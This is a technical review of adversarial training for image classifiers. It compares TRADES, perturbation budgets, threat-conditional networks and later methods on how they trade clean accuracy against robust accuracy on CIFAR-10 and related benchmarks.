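Plain adversarial training minimises the loss on the attacked copy of each image and has no separate term for the clean one. It still encourages clean accuracy indirectly, because the attacker can leave the image unchanged. But it gives equal weight to clean error (images misclassified without an attack) and boundary error (images misclassified only when attacked). Robust error is the sum of the two, so if a change to the network removes two points of boundary error and adds one point of clean error, robust error falls by a point and the objective favours the change.

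### An example where the most accurate classifier is the least robust

Zhang and colleagues illustrated the conflict with points spread evenly between 0 and 1. If the attacker can move each point by up to 0.1, this range is divided into ten strips of width 0.1, with labels alternating between −1 and +1.

A classifier that follows the strips makes no clean errors, but every point is within 0.1 of a boundary, so the attacker can change every answer. A classifier that always answers +1 is wrong on half the points, but the attacker can't change any of its answers. A compromise could follow the strips up to 0.4 and answer +1 from there on.

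| Classifier | Clean error | Boundary error | Robust error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows every strip | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Follows the first four strips | 30% | 40% | 70% |
| Always answers +1 | 50% | 0% | 50% |

This trade-off applies to every classifier. To resist every attack on a point, a classifier must give the same label 0.1 away in the neighbouring strip, where the correct label is the opposite. Each point it classifies robustly is therefore matched by a clean error on another point, so its robust accuracy can't exceed its clean error.

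The conflict is this severe because points with opposite labels lie within the perturbation budget of each other. No two CIFAR-10 training images from different classes are that close when the budget is 8/255, so the example shows how a trade-off can arise but is weak evidence of how large it is on photographs.

### The TRADES loss

Zhang and colleagues gave the two kinds of error separate terms in a training objective they called TRADES. In its usual form, the objective is

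$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \mathcal{D}}\Big[L\big(f_\theta(x), y\big) + \beta \max_{\delta \in S} \mathrm{KL}\big(f_\theta(x)\,\|\,f_\theta(x+\delta)\big)\Big]$$

where f(x) stands for the network's class probabilities. The first term is the ordinary loss on the clean image. The second measures how far an attacker can move the probabilities away from those for the clean image, and β sets its weight. A small β favours clean accuracy, and a large one favours stable predictions. In the example with strips, the best classifier approaches the one that follows every strip as β shrinks towards zero, and the one that always answers +1 as β grows.

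A two-class example shows how this differs from plain adversarial training. Suppose network A gives the correct class a probability of 90% on a clean image and 60% after the attack, while network B gives it 70% and 60%.

| Objective | Loss of network A | Loss of network B |
|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| TRADES, β = 1 | 0.33 | 0.38 |
| TRADES, β = 6 | 1.46 | 0.49 |

Plain adversarial training gives networks A and B the same loss because it uses only the attacked image. The TRADES loss is lower for A, the more confident network, when β is 1, and lower for B, the more stable one, when β is 6.

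The training attack also maximises the difference between the network's predictions on the clean and perturbed images, instead of the loss on the true label. At the clean image the two predictions are identical and the gradient is zero, so the attack starts from a tiny random perturbation.

For two classes, Zhang and colleagues proved that a closely related sum is an upper bound on how far the robust error exceeds the lowest possible clean error, and that no tighter bound of this kind holds for every distribution. The bound holds for any positive β, so the theory doesn't determine which value to use. The extension to ten classes is a heuristic.

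The second term does not use the label, so it also discourages the network from changing a wrong answer. Some later methods address this weakness by treating misclassified images differently.

### The effect of β on CIFAR-10

Zhang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 at each of ten values of β, with a perturbation budget of 0.031, almost exactly 8/255. They measured robust accuracy with 20-step PGD. The table gives eight of the ten results.

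| β | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.31% | 26.53% |
| 0.2 | 89.56% | 37.71% |
| 0.4 | 87.91% | 41.50% |
| 1 | 87.01% | 44.68% |
| 2 | 85.22% | 48.22% |
| 3 | 83.82% | 49.67% |
| 4 | 82.90% | 50.25% |
| 5 | 81.72% | 50.64% |

Raising β reduces clean accuracy less per point of robust accuracy gained when β is small. Raising it from 0.1 to 0.2 added 11.2 points of robust accuracy and removed less than two points of clean accuracy. Raising it from 4 to 5 added only 0.4 points of robust accuracy and removed 1.2 points of clean accuracy.

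A larger network gained more robust accuracy for each point of clean accuracy it lost. For a WideResNet-34-10, raising β from 1 to 6 lowered clean accuracy from 88.64% to 84.92% and raised robust accuracy from 49.14% to 56.61%, a gain of about two points for each point lost. The ResNet-18 gained only about 1.1 points for each point lost between β = 1 and β = 5. This fits the earlier evidence that wide networks can put more emphasis on robustness with a smaller loss of clean accuracy.

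The same WideResNet-34-10 reached 95.29% with standard training, so its clean-accuracy gap was 6.65 points at β = 1 and 10.37 points at β = 6. More than a third of the gap at β = 6, the value most later papers use for comparison, therefore comes from the choice of β. (The robust accuracies are somewhat too high. AutoAttack later lowered the figure for β = 6 from 56.61% to 53.08%.)

On MNIST, gaining robustness reduces clean accuracy much less. At a perturbation budget of 0.1, raising β from 0.1 to 5 increased robust accuracy from 91.09% to 95.65%, while clean accuracy fell only from 99.41% to 99.16%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this is because digits are easier to classify.

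### Changing the training budget

Training against smaller perturbations also preserves clean accuracy. In *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels*, Hou and Liu (2026) trained two architectures with plain adversarial training at five perturbation budgets. The robust accuracies below come from AutoAttack at 8/255, whatever the training budget.

| Training budget | ResNet-18, clean | ResNet-18, robust | WideResNet-28-10, clean | WideResNet-28-10, robust |
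|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95.09% | 0.00% | 95.37% | 0.00% |
| 1/255 | 93.09% | 7.12% | 94.67% | 7.42% |
| 2/255 | 91.11% | 17.95% | 93.22% | 19.96% |
| 4/255 | 88.51% | 26.78% | 90.91% | 31.49% |
| 8/255 | 84.07% | 31.29% | 86.40% | 37.51% |

The WideResNet lost 0.7 points of clean accuracy at a perturbation budget of 1/255, 2.2 at 2/255, 4.5 at 4/255 and 9.0 at 8/255. The ResNet-18 lost more at every budget. The relative difference was largest at 1/255, where the ResNet-18 lost 2.0 points.

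A larger training budget can lower robust accuracy against a weak attacker, as well as clean accuracy. When the attacker can change each value by at most 2/255, the WideResNet trained at 4/255 classifies 79.14% of images correctly under AutoAttack, and the one trained at 8/255 classifies 75.03%.

The robust accuracy in this study is low, at 37.51% for a training budget of 8/255. Gowal and colleagues reached 50.80% with the same architecture and budget, under similarly strong attacks. They kept the version of the network that was most robust on validation images during training. Their penalty on large weights was also 25 times stronger, and they found that removing it lowered robust accuracy by about five points. The table is therefore a better guide to how clean accuracy falls than to how much robustness each budget can provide.

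Clean accuracy keeps falling as the training budget rises beyond 8/255. *SORA* reports results for N-FGSM, a single-step method that adds strong random noise before its gradient step. N-FGSM's clean accuracy was 87.40% at a budget of 4/255, 79.05% at 8/255, 69.36% at 12/255 and 61.20% at 16/255, a fall of about two points for every additional 1/255.

Training with a larger budget adds little protection at 8/255. *Make Some Noise* (2022), the paper that introduced N-FGSM, tested budgets up to 16/255 with several other single-step methods. The largest gain in robust accuracy at 8/255 was from 48.14% to 50.6%, while clean accuracy fell from 81.9% to 73.29%. Several methods became less robust. *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds* (2022) reports a ResNet-18 trained at 16/255 with 71.64% clean accuracy, 47.59% robust accuracy at 8/255 and 25.91% at 16/255.

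Optimisation can also fail at large budgets. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Large Perturbations* (2020), the training loss did not fall when training at these budgets started from scratch. Starting from a network already trained at 8/255 worked for budgets of 16/255 and 32/255, but starting from a standard network did not help. A poor result at a large budget may therefore partly reflect unsuccessful training as well as the trade-off between accuracy and robustness.

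### Moving along the curve and moving the curve

Each value of β or of the training budget produces a network with a certain clean and robust accuracy. Plotting one accuracy against the other gives a trade-off curve for that architecture, training set and test attack. Changing β moves the network along this curve, raising one accuracy and lowering the other. A real improvement shifts the curve, giving higher robust accuracy at the same clean accuracy, or higher clean accuracy at the same robust accuracy.

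A new objective can seem more robust only because it gives up more clean accuracy, without improving the trade-off between the two. Gowal and colleagues checked this for TRADES by comparing it with plain adversarial training at a slightly larger perturbation budget. The table shows their results for a WideResNet-28-10, with and without 500,000 additional web images. All tests used a budget of 8/255.

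| Objective and training budget | Clean, CIFAR-10 only | Robust, CIFAR-10 only | Clean, with web images | Robust, with web images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, attack on the prediction, 8/255 | 88.21% | 48.53% | 91.86% | 56.89% |
| Plain, 8/255 | 84.85% | 50.80% | 90.93% | 58.41% |
| Plain, 9.6/255 | 83.60% | 51.81% | 89.39% | 58.77% |
| TRADES, 8/255 | 82.74% | 51.91% | 88.36% | 59.45% |
| TRADES, 9.6/255 | 81.85% | 52.50% | 85.79% | 58.64% |

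Without web images, TRADES is 1.1 points more robust than plain adversarial training at the usual perturbation budget. Raising the budget for plain adversarial training to 9.6/255 cuts that lead to 0.1 points, and the plain network still has slightly higher clean accuracy. Most of the apparent advantage of TRADES in this comparison therefore comes from being at a different point on the trade-off curve between clean and robust accuracy. Adding the web images shifts the curve itself, raising clean accuracy by four to six points and robust accuracy by six to eight and a half with either objective.

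In the first row, the attack maximises the change in prediction, as in TRADES, but the network trains only on the attacked image and its true label. This raises clean accuracy by 3.4 points and lowers robust accuracy by 2.3. Weakening the ordinary attack from ten steps to two has a similar effect, giving 87.84% clean and 47.75% robust accuracy.

Adding clean images to the training batches also raises clean accuracy and lowers robustness. Tsipras and colleagues found this with an equal mix of clean and adversarial images at a perturbation budget of 8/255, and saw the same trade-off at smaller budgets. They observed that the loss of robustness was usually roughly proportional to the gain in clean accuracy.

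Small differences in accuracy are hard to interpret because training is noisy. When Gowal and colleagues repeated their training runs, clean accuracy varied by more than a percentage point, so a one-point gain from a single run may be due to chance.

Testing with a weak attack can also make a method seem to improve the trade-off between clean and robust accuracy when it doesn't. Gowal and colleagues trained a network against an attack that maximises the margin by which the highest wrong score exceeds the correct one. The network beat plain adversarial training on both clean accuracy (85.12% against 84.85%) and robust accuracy under 40 steps of PGD (54.72% against 53.87%). Under their stronger set of attacks, its robust accuracy was 48.79%, two points below that of plain adversarial training.

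A better loss function might still improve the trade-off between clean and robust accuracy. In *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory*, Zhong (2025) studied a family of losses that includes the usual cross-entropy and developed smooth versions for adversarial training. In every setting tested, networks trained with these smooth losses had higher clean and robust accuracy than the TRADES networks of Gowal and colleagues. The tests included AutoAttack. Moving along a single trade-off curve can't improve both measures, but the gain could come from better tuning, the loss itself, or both.

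### One model for several threat levels

Hou and Liu also built the Threat Conditional Network, which lets the user adjust the trade-off between clean accuracy and robustness after training. The network takes a budget ε as input along with each image.

1. Sine and cosine functions with randomly chosen frequencies turn the single number ε into a long vector. This makes it easier for the network to respond differently to nearby budgets.
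2. A small additional network turns that vector into a scale Γ(ε) and a shift B(ε) for each channel of a layer.
3. The layer's output F(x) becomes

$$\big(1+\Gamma(\varepsilon)\big)\odot F(x) + B(\varepsilon)$$

where ⊙ means that each channel has its own multiplier. All the other weights stay the same at every setting.

During training, the procedure repeatedly picks a budget ε from 0, 1/255, 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255, attacks the image within that budget and gives the network ε. It picks zero with probability M/(M + 4), so a larger M puts more emphasis on clean images. The extra parts add only 4.6% to the weights of a ResNet-18, so one network can replace five separately trained ones.

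With M = 1, Hou and Liu's WideResNet-28-10 reached 94.19% clean accuracy with ε set to zero, and 48.27% robust accuracy under PGD at 8/255 with ε set to 8/255. Getting both results requires knowing in advance whether an image has been attacked, so that ε can be set to match. Plain adversarial training at 8/255 gave 86.40% clean and 45.09% robust accuracy in the same study.

For the ResNet-18, they also report what happens when the setting stays fixed:

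| ResNet-18 | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, PGD at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional network, set to 0 | 93.85% | 11.68% |
| Conditional network, set to 1/255 | 92.86% | 22.16% |
| Conditional network, set to 8/255 | 87.44% | 45.16% |
| Plain, trained at 4/255 | 88.51% | 36.57% |
| Plain, trained at 8/255 | 84.07% | 43.10% |

The headline result for this network combines 93.85% from the first row with 45.16% from the third, but no single setting in the table achieves both. Hou and Liu acknowledge that the network needs the threat level as an input, and they leave the case where the threat level is unknown to future work.

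Under AutoAttack, the conditional ResNet-18 does not improve the trade-off between clean and robust accuracy. With its setting fixed at 8/255, it has 25.28% robust accuracy, compared with 31.29% for the plain ResNet-18 trained at 8/255. The plain network trained at 4/255 beats it on both measures, with 26.78% robust accuracy and 88.51% clean accuracy. The conditional network seemed to improve the trade-off under a weaker attack, where its robust accuracy was 45.16% and it beat the plain network trained at 8/255 on both measures.

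The WideResNet-28-10 shows the same weakness. With M = 2, its robust accuracy at 8/255 falls from 46.63% under PGD to 24.47% under AutoAttack, 13 points below plain adversarial training. In Hou and Liu's own AutoAttack results, both conditional networks match or surpass the best plain one only at 1/255, despite their claim that their network does so under every attack and budget.

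## Which changes to adversarial training have narrowed the gap?

A change to adversarial training narrows the gap usefully only if robust accuracy does not fall. Otherwise, it has only traded robustness for clean accuracy. The clearest success is in *Rethinking Invariance Regularization in Adversarial Training to Improve Robustness-Accuracy Trade-off* (Waseda, Chang and Echizen, 2024). Its best WideResNet-34-10, trained only on CIFAR-10's own images, has 90.06% clean accuracy and 54.03% robust accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 84.33% and 51.75% for TRADES in the same study. A standard network of this design reaches about 95.3% clean accuracy, so the gap fell from 11 points to about five. Other methods gain less, or raise clean accuracy by giving up robustness.

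### Weaker attacks on images near the boundary

Ordinary PGD keeps raising the loss for all ten steps, even after the network has misclassified the image. Attacked cats can end up deep among the images the network classifies as dogs, and attacked dogs among the cats. In *Attacks Which Do Not Kill Training Make Adversarial Learning Stronger*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2020) argue that a network can't fit this mixture without becoming less accurate. They observed the mixing in a late layer of a small network trained on two CIFAR-10 classes. The activations for clean images formed two separate groups, but those for images attacked with 20 steps of PGD overlapped heavily.

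Their remedy, friendly adversarial training, uses the least harmful perturbation that still fools the network by a margin ρ:

$$\tilde{x} = \arg\min_{x' \in x+S} L(\theta, x', y) \quad \text{subject to} \quad L(\theta, x', y) - \min_{k} L(\theta, x', k) \ge \rho$$

where k runs over the classes. In practice, they approximate this by stopping PGD early:

1. Check the network's answer before each step.
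2. While the answer is right, keep attacking, up to the usual limit of ten steps.
3. Once the answer is wrong, take τ more steps and stop.

With τ = 1, an image that the network first misclassifies after three steps gets four steps in total. An image misclassified before any attack gets one, and an image that the network never misclassifies gets all ten. The attack therefore becomes stronger as the network becomes more robust, and training needs fewer gradient computations.

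Under 20-step PGD, friendly training seemed to raise clean accuracy without reducing robustness. A WideResNet-32-10 reached 89.34% clean and 46.13% robust accuracy, compared with 87.30% and 45.80% for plain adversarial training. Zhang, Xu and colleagues concluded that robustness need not reduce clean accuracy. Under AutoAttack, however, Waseda and colleagues quote 43.05% robust accuracy for friendly training, while their own WideResNet-34-10 with plain adversarial training has 86.06% clean and 46.26% robust accuracy. Friendly training is thus 3.3 points better on clean images and 3.2 points worse under attack. Gowal and colleagues got almost the same trade-off just by cutting the training attack from ten steps to two.

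Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2022), in *Reducing Excessive Margin to Achieve a Better Accuracy vs. Robustness Trade-Off*, found that adversarial training moves the decision boundary farther from images than necessary in some adversarial directions. Their helper-based adversarial training limits this by adding deliberately mislabelled examples. For example, if attacks push a cat image towards "dog", an image farther in that direction can be labelled "dog", which stops the region classified as cat from growing too large. *Towards the Desirable Decision Boundary by Moderate-Margin Adversarial Training* (2022) also reports excessive margins and uses a teacher network to reduce them.

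Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli list a ResNet-18 with 84.90% clean and 49.08% robust accuracy on their code page, *Helper-based Adversarial Training*. The ResNet-18 that Pang and colleagues trained with TRADES had 81.47% and 49.14%, which suggests a gain of more than three points of clean accuracy at about the same robustness, although the training recipes differed. On CIFAR-100, the helper-based method seems to trade some robustness for clean accuracy. A published result for a ResNet-18 trained this way is 59.19% clean and 23.75% robust accuracy, compared with 56.56% and 25.02% for plain adversarial training in another study.

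### How much do boundary images contribute to robustness?

Other researchers have instead given boundary images more weight. *Robust Alignment* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) includes two such methods, GAIRAT and MAIL, in a comparison on PreActResNet-18, a variant of ResNet-18. GAIRAT has 78.70% clean and 37.70% robust accuracy, and MAIL has 79.50% and 39.60%. Plain adversarial training with weight averaging, which averages the network's weights over many points in training, is better on both measures, with 83.50% and 49.89%.

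Wang, Ye and colleagues studied how boundary images affect adversarial training, using a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. They defined a boundary image as one that the network classifies correctly but that a perturbation of 0.8/255, a tenth of the usual budget, can cause it to misclassify. When they limited the attack on these images to 0.8/255, or removed it, and attacked the other images at full strength, robust accuracy barely changed. Using a suitable small perturbation on the boundary images raised clean accuracy. Weakening the attack on the other images instead sharply reduced robustness. Boundary images are presumably a small share of the training set, which may partly explain why they had so little effect on robustness.

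They argue that full-strength attacks on boundary images complicate the decision boundary without teaching the network anything that carries over to new images. Their method, Robust Alignment Adversarial Training, therefore gives these images a fixed, smaller perturbation. It also adds a penalty based on two randomly altered copies of the same picture, ẋ and ẍ:

$$L\Big(f\big(\lambda \dot{x}' + (1-\lambda)\ddot{x}'\big),\;\; \lambda f(\dot{x}) + (1-\lambda) f(\ddot{x})\Big)$$

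where a prime marks an attacked copy and λ is between 0 and 1. If the network gives "horse" a probability of 70% on one clean copy and 90% on the other, its answer for an equal blend of the two attacked copies should be 80%. The aim is for predictions to change gradually as the image changes, rather than for every version of a picture to get the same output. Because the target comes from the clean copies, the penalty also discourages changes under attack, as TRADES does.

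Wang, Ye and colleagues' changes raised clean accuracy on ResNet-18 from 82.92% with plain adversarial training to 83.69%, and robust accuracy from 46.74% to 47.94%. Cons-AT, an earlier method that compares two attacked copies of each picture, had already reached 83.42% and 47.72%, so the gain over it is about as large as the variation between runs. The improvement is small, but it doesn't depend on a weak starting point. Adding the changes to ReBAT, a stronger training method, raised clean accuracy from 82.09% to 82.76% and robust accuracy from 50.72% to 51.65% on PreActResNet-18.

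### Hard images that the network memorises

In *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) ranked CIFAR-10's training images by how often a network misclassified them during training. They then removed either the 10,000 hardest or the 10,000 easiest images and adversarially trained a WideResNet-28-10 on the rest.

| Training images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
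|---|---|---|
| All 50,000 | 87.19% | 51.80% |
| Without the 10,000 easiest | 87.27% | 49.71% |
| Without the 10,000 hardest | 84.70% | 53.36% |

Training on the hard images raises clean accuracy by 2.5 points and lowers robust accuracy by 1.6. Lee and colleagues attribute this to memorisation. The network could learn to classify up to 100% of the 5,000 hardest images correctly under attack when they were in the training set, but almost none when they were left out. Accuracy on easy images did not collapse in this way when they were left out.

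Another experiment used only 10,000 training images, either the hardest or the easiest. Standard training worked about equally well on both sets, with clean test accuracy of 77.60% for the hardest and 78.46% for the easiest. Adversarial training on the easiest images gave 61.63% clean and 39.56% robust accuracy. On the hardest images, it gave only 19.92% clean accuracy and 8.68% robust accuracy, which is below the 10% expected from guessing.

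They explain these results with a model in which hard images lack the robust feature that normal images have. Hard images contain only fragile features and a "memorisation feature", which seems reliable in training but is fragile in new images. Adversarial training gives no weight to the ordinary fragile features. It divides its weight between the robust feature and the memorisation feature in proportion to the numbers of normal and hard images, so 40,000 normal images and 10,000 hard ones give a ratio of four to one. Adding hard images therefore shifts weight away from the robust feature and lowers robust accuracy. Clean accuracy falls on normal images and rises on hard ones, so the net effect depends on the mix. The model assumes that memorisation behaves this way, so the experiments on real images are stronger evidence.

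Removing hard images discards information that improves clean accuracy, so Lee and colleagues keep them and soften their labels instead. The target probability for the correct class is

$$\lambda_i = 1 - (1-\lambda)\,s_i$$

where sᵢ is the image's difficulty, scaled from 0 for the easiest to 1 for the hardest, and λ is the target for the hardest. The other nine classes share the remainder equally. With λ = 0.7, the easiest image keeps a target of 100%, an image of medium difficulty gets 85% and the hardest gets 70%. Training measures difficulty for 90 passes through the data and then applies the softened labels.

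Varying the amount of label softening with image difficulty raised robust accuracy from 51.80% to 54.03% and left clean accuracy almost unchanged, at 87.13%. Softening every label by the same average amount gave only 51.99% robust accuracy, so the benefit comes from treating hard images differently. The study measured robust accuracy with Adaptive Auto Attack, not AutoAttack, so these figures are comparable only with each other. The method does not directly narrow the clean-accuracy gap, but training with a smaller perturbation budget could trade some of the added robustness for clean accuracy.

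Both sets of experiments suggest that the hardest training images matter more for clean accuracy than for robustness. The results differ on whether attacking these images at full strength harms robustness, perhaps because the researchers chose different images. The network classifies all of Wang, Ye and colleagues' boundary images correctly, whereas Lee and colleagues rank as hardest the images it misclassifies most often.

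### Guidance from a standard network

A standard network already classifies clean images well, so a robust network can use it as a teacher. Cui, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Learnable Boundary Guided Adversarial Training*, train two networks together. The standard network g learns from clean images and their labels. The robust network f sees the attacked version of each image and learns to reproduce the logits that g gives for the clean one:

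$$L\big(g(x), y\big) + \big\|f(x') - g(x)\big\|^2$$

The standard network's logits contain more information than the label. For a particular cat image, they may show that "dog" is a plausible second choice and "truck" is not. The robust network can therefore learn where the standard network's class boundaries lie, as well as which class is correct.

Waseda and colleagues repeated this method on a WideResNet-34-10, with only a ResNet-18 as the teacher. Clean accuracy was 88.19%, 3.9 points above TRADES, and robust accuracy was 52.56%, 0.8 points above. ARREST, a 2023 method by Suzuki and colleagues, trains the robust network to match a fixed standard network's internal features instead of its logits. On the same architecture, its published clean accuracy is 90.24%, which is higher than that of TRADES, but its robust accuracy is lower, at 50.20%.

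Some methods also use the network's own outputs as training targets. They perturb images to make the correct class easier for the network to recognise, producing inverse adversarial examples, and use its high-confidence outputs on these as targets for the attacked images. Luo and colleagues found that this shifts the network's attention from the object to the background. Removing all influence of the background is not a good solution either, because when they removed backgrounds from ImageNet pictures, accuracy fell substantially for some classes, though it stayed level or rose for others.

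Their method therefore estimates the background's effect on each image by covering the object with noise and comparing a separate classifier's confidence in the correct class before and after. A small predictor learns from these comparisons how much of the background's contribution to remove from the target. Even so, their WideResNet-28-10 is about 1.6 points less accurate on clean images than the one Wang, Ye and colleagues trained with plain adversarial training.

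### Separate normalisation for clean and attacked images

Waseda and colleagues think guidance works partly because it keeps clean and attacked images apart. They identify two problems with the many methods, including TRADES, that pass both through one network and penalise differences between the results.

The penalty can shrink the difference between the clean and attacked images' features by moving either set towards the other, but moving the clean features towards the attacked ones damages useful information. In experiments with a simple penalty of this kind, its gradient opposed that of the classification loss for over 40% of the network's weights. The proposed method therefore holds the clean features fixed when computing the penalty's gradient, so the penalty can only pull the attacked features towards the clean ones.

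The other problem is batch normalisation, which subtracts each channel's mean and divides by its standard deviation. During training, it computes both from the current batch of images and keeps running averages for use after training. Clean and attacked images have different statistics, so statistics computed from a mixture suit neither. Waseda and colleagues give clean and attacked images separate normalisation layers and share all the other weights.

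Xie, Tan and colleagues had used separate normalisation in *Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition* (2020) to raise clean accuracy on ImageNet, where robustness was not the aim. To get the best clean and robust accuracy from that design, someone has to know whether each test image has been attacked and choose the layers accordingly. Waseda and colleagues use the clean layers only in training and classify every test image with the attacked ones. Their full loss is

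$$\alpha\, L\big(f(x'), y\big) + (1-\alpha)\, L\big(f_{c}(x), y\big) + \gamma\,\mathrm{Dist}\big(h(z'),\, \bar{z}_{c}\big)$$

where f_c is the network with its clean normalisation layers, z′ and z̄_c are the features of the attacked and clean images, and the bar means that the clean features stay fixed. A small extra network h, which makes training more stable, predicts the clean features from the attacked ones. The weight α equals the clean accuracy on the training set in the previous pass, so attacked images count for more as clean accuracy improves.

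The table shows the effect of the two main changes on CIFAR-10, without the extra network or the automatic weighting.

| Training method | ResNet-18, clean | ResNet-18, robust | WideResNet-34-10, clean | WideResNet-34-10, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple penalty | 82.93% | 46.50% | 86.25% | 41.17% |
| Clean features held fixed | 82.47% | 45.21% | 86.60% | 42.04% |
| Separate normalisation | 84.35% | 47.96% | 87.13% | 47.31% |
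| Both | 85.51% | 49.30% | 88.27% | 47.98% |

Separate normalisation alone helps both networks. Holding the clean features fixed removes most of the conflict between gradients, but it makes the ResNet-18 slightly worse unless normalisation is also separate. Conflicting gradients therefore can't be the main reason for the lost accuracy.

The same changes raised the clean accuracy of a ResNet-18 trained with TRADES from 81.25% to 85.62% and left its robust accuracy at about 48.5%. Guidance from a standard network gave similar results in the same test, with 85.50% clean accuracy and 49.26% robust accuracy. This similarity supports the idea that a second network helps by separating the two kinds of image.

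The choice of normalisation layers also has a large effect after training. With the attacked layers, the complete ResNet-18 has 87.93% clean accuracy and 52.13% accuracy under 20-step PGD. Switching to the clean layers, with every other weight unchanged, raises clean accuracy to 92.84% but lowers accuracy under PGD to 1.98%. The shared weights can therefore support clean accuracy 4.91 points higher, but only with normalisation that removes nearly all the robustness.

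### Which methods improve both accuracies?

The table compares methods within each study, where the network and training images are the same. All the networks were trained on CIFAR-10 alone and tested against perturbations of up to 8/255. Robust accuracy was measured with AutoAttack, except in the rows from Lee and colleagues.

| Study and method | ResNet-18, clean | ResNet-18, robust | WideResNet, clean | WideResNet, robust |
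|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waseda and colleagues (WideResNet-34-10): plain | 83.77% | 42.42% | 86.06% | 46.26% |
| TRADES | 81.25% | 48.54% | 84.33% | 51.75% |
| Friendly training (quoted) | – | – | 89.34% | 43.05% |
| Guidance from a standard network | 85.00% | 48.85% | 88.19% | 52.56% |
| Asymmetric method | 87.82% | 49.02% | 90.89% | 50.77% |
| Asymmetric method, weight averaging | 86.44% | 50.28% | 90.06% | 54.03% |
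| Wang, Ye and colleagues (WideResNet-28-10): plain | 82.92% | 46.74% | 87.49% | 50.96% |
| TRADES | 79.67% | 47.62% | 85.35% | 51.88% |
| Robust Alignment | 83.69% | 47.94% | 87.54% | 51.76% |
| Lee and colleagues (WideResNet-28-10): plain | – | – | 87.19% | 51.80% |
| Labels softened by difficulty | – | – | 87.13% | 54.03% |
| Distillation and weight averaging | – | – | 88.28% | 53.49% |

(The asymmetric method is the one by Waseda and colleagues that combines fixed clean features with separate normalisation.)

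Their plain ResNet-18 is a weak baseline, more than four points less robust than the one Wang, Ye and colleagues trained, which has similar clean accuracy. TRADES is a fairer comparison. Without weight averaging, the asymmetric method's clean accuracy is 6.6 points higher than that of TRADES on both networks. Its robust accuracy is half a point higher on the ResNet-18 but one point lower on the WideResNet.

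Waseda and colleagues tested whether that was only a trade between clean accuracy and robustness. They trained WideResNet-34-10 with different budgets and compared it with TRADES-AWP, a stronger version of TRADES that also trains against small harmful changes to the network's weights.

| Method | Training budget | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES-AWP | 4/255 | 89.36% | 50.67% |
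| Asymmetric method | 8/255 | 90.81% | 51.19% |
| TRADES-AWP | 5/255 | 87.76% | 52.63% |
| Asymmetric method | 9/255 | 89.83% | 52.60% |
| TRADES-AWP | 8/255 | 84.88% | 55.35% |

The asymmetric method is 6.6 points more accurate on clean images than ordinary TRADES, but training TRADES-AWP with a smaller budget can achieve much of the same gain. At 52.6% robust accuracy, the asymmetric method is still two points more accurate on clean images than TRADES-AWP trained this way, so it does improve the trade-off. Its clean accuracy is also above 88.71%, RobustBench's record for comparably robust networks trained without additional images.

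Modules that change a network's internal activations give mixed results. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (Gonçalves, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight add-on methods on a ResNet-18 with 85.04% clean and 44.28% robust accuracy. Two improved both measures. FPCM, which adjusts the high- and low-frequency parts of the features, reached 85.51% clean and 46.14% robust accuracy, and RiFT, a fine-tuning method, reached 85.57% and 46.21%.

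Their own module, A3, learns to scale down activations that mislead the network. It lowered clean accuracy to 84.37% and raised robust accuracy to 47.28%. Robust accuracy rose by 9.5 points under 20-step PGD but by only 3 under AutoAttack. The other five modules lowered clean accuracy by 2 to 4.5 points, and two of them also lowered robust accuracy.

*Parameter Interpolation Adversarial Training for Robust Image Classification* (2025) reports a gain of 0.40 points in AutoAttack accuracy over the best of four older methods on a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18. On CIFAR-100, the method's clean accuracy is 56.04%, below the 56.56% that Wang, Ye and colleagues measured for plain adversarial training.

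### Do the gains last with larger networks and more images?

On CIFAR-10, Robust Alignment's gain in clean accuracy over plain adversarial training nearly disappears on a larger network, falling from 0.77 points on ResNet-18 to 0.05 on WideResNet-28-10. With the same change of network, the gain falls from 1.97 points to −0.06 on CIFAR-100 but rises from 0.45 to 1.53 on Tiny ImageNet.

The asymmetric method keeps its advantage better on larger networks. It improves clean accuracy over plain adversarial training by 4.1 points on ResNet-18 and 4.8 on WideResNet-34-10. On CIFAR-100, it raises the WideResNet-34-10's clean accuracy from 59.83% to 72.51% with almost no change in robustness. On the still larger WideResNet-70-16, also on CIFAR-100, Zhong's smooth loss beat TRADES by 2.54 points in clean accuracy and 1.12 in robust accuracy.

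Another approach, for large pre-trained networks, is to leave most of the weights unchanged. In *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training*, Wang, Ding and Wang (2026) adversarially trained ViT-B, a vision transformer pre-trained on ImageNet. They found that 5% of its weights accounted for 67.7% of the total gradient. Setting those weights to zero after training cut accuracy under PGD from 43.60% to 3.70%, while zeroing a random 5% left it at 39.48%. Zeroing the high-gradient weights also cut clean accuracy from 85.04% to 29.82%, so they matter for more than robustness.

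They then trained only the most important weights, 3.6% of the network, and kept the rest at their pre-trained values. The resulting network was more robust than a ViT-B with all its weights trained adversarially, and 3.04 points more accurate on clean images than one trained with LoRA, a common method that learns a small set of additional weights. However, these networks have low clean accuracy compared with the ViT-B/2 that Wu and colleagues trained on generated images, which reaches 94.35%.

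Softening labels by difficulty helps less when training uses additional images. When Lee and colleagues combined this softening with robust self-training, which uses such images, robust accuracy rose by 0.55 points and clean accuracy fell by 0.39. With TRADES on CIFAR-10 alone, robust accuracy rose by 1.11 points and clean accuracy fell by 0.30.

Helper-based training also shows only a small advantage when more images are available. Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli trained a WideResNet-28-10 with helper examples and additional data, reaching 88.16% clean and 60.97% robust accuracy. Rebuffi and colleagues came within a percentage point of both figures with the same architecture and one million generated images, but no helper examples. The training recipes also differed in other ways, so even that small difference may not come from the helper examples.

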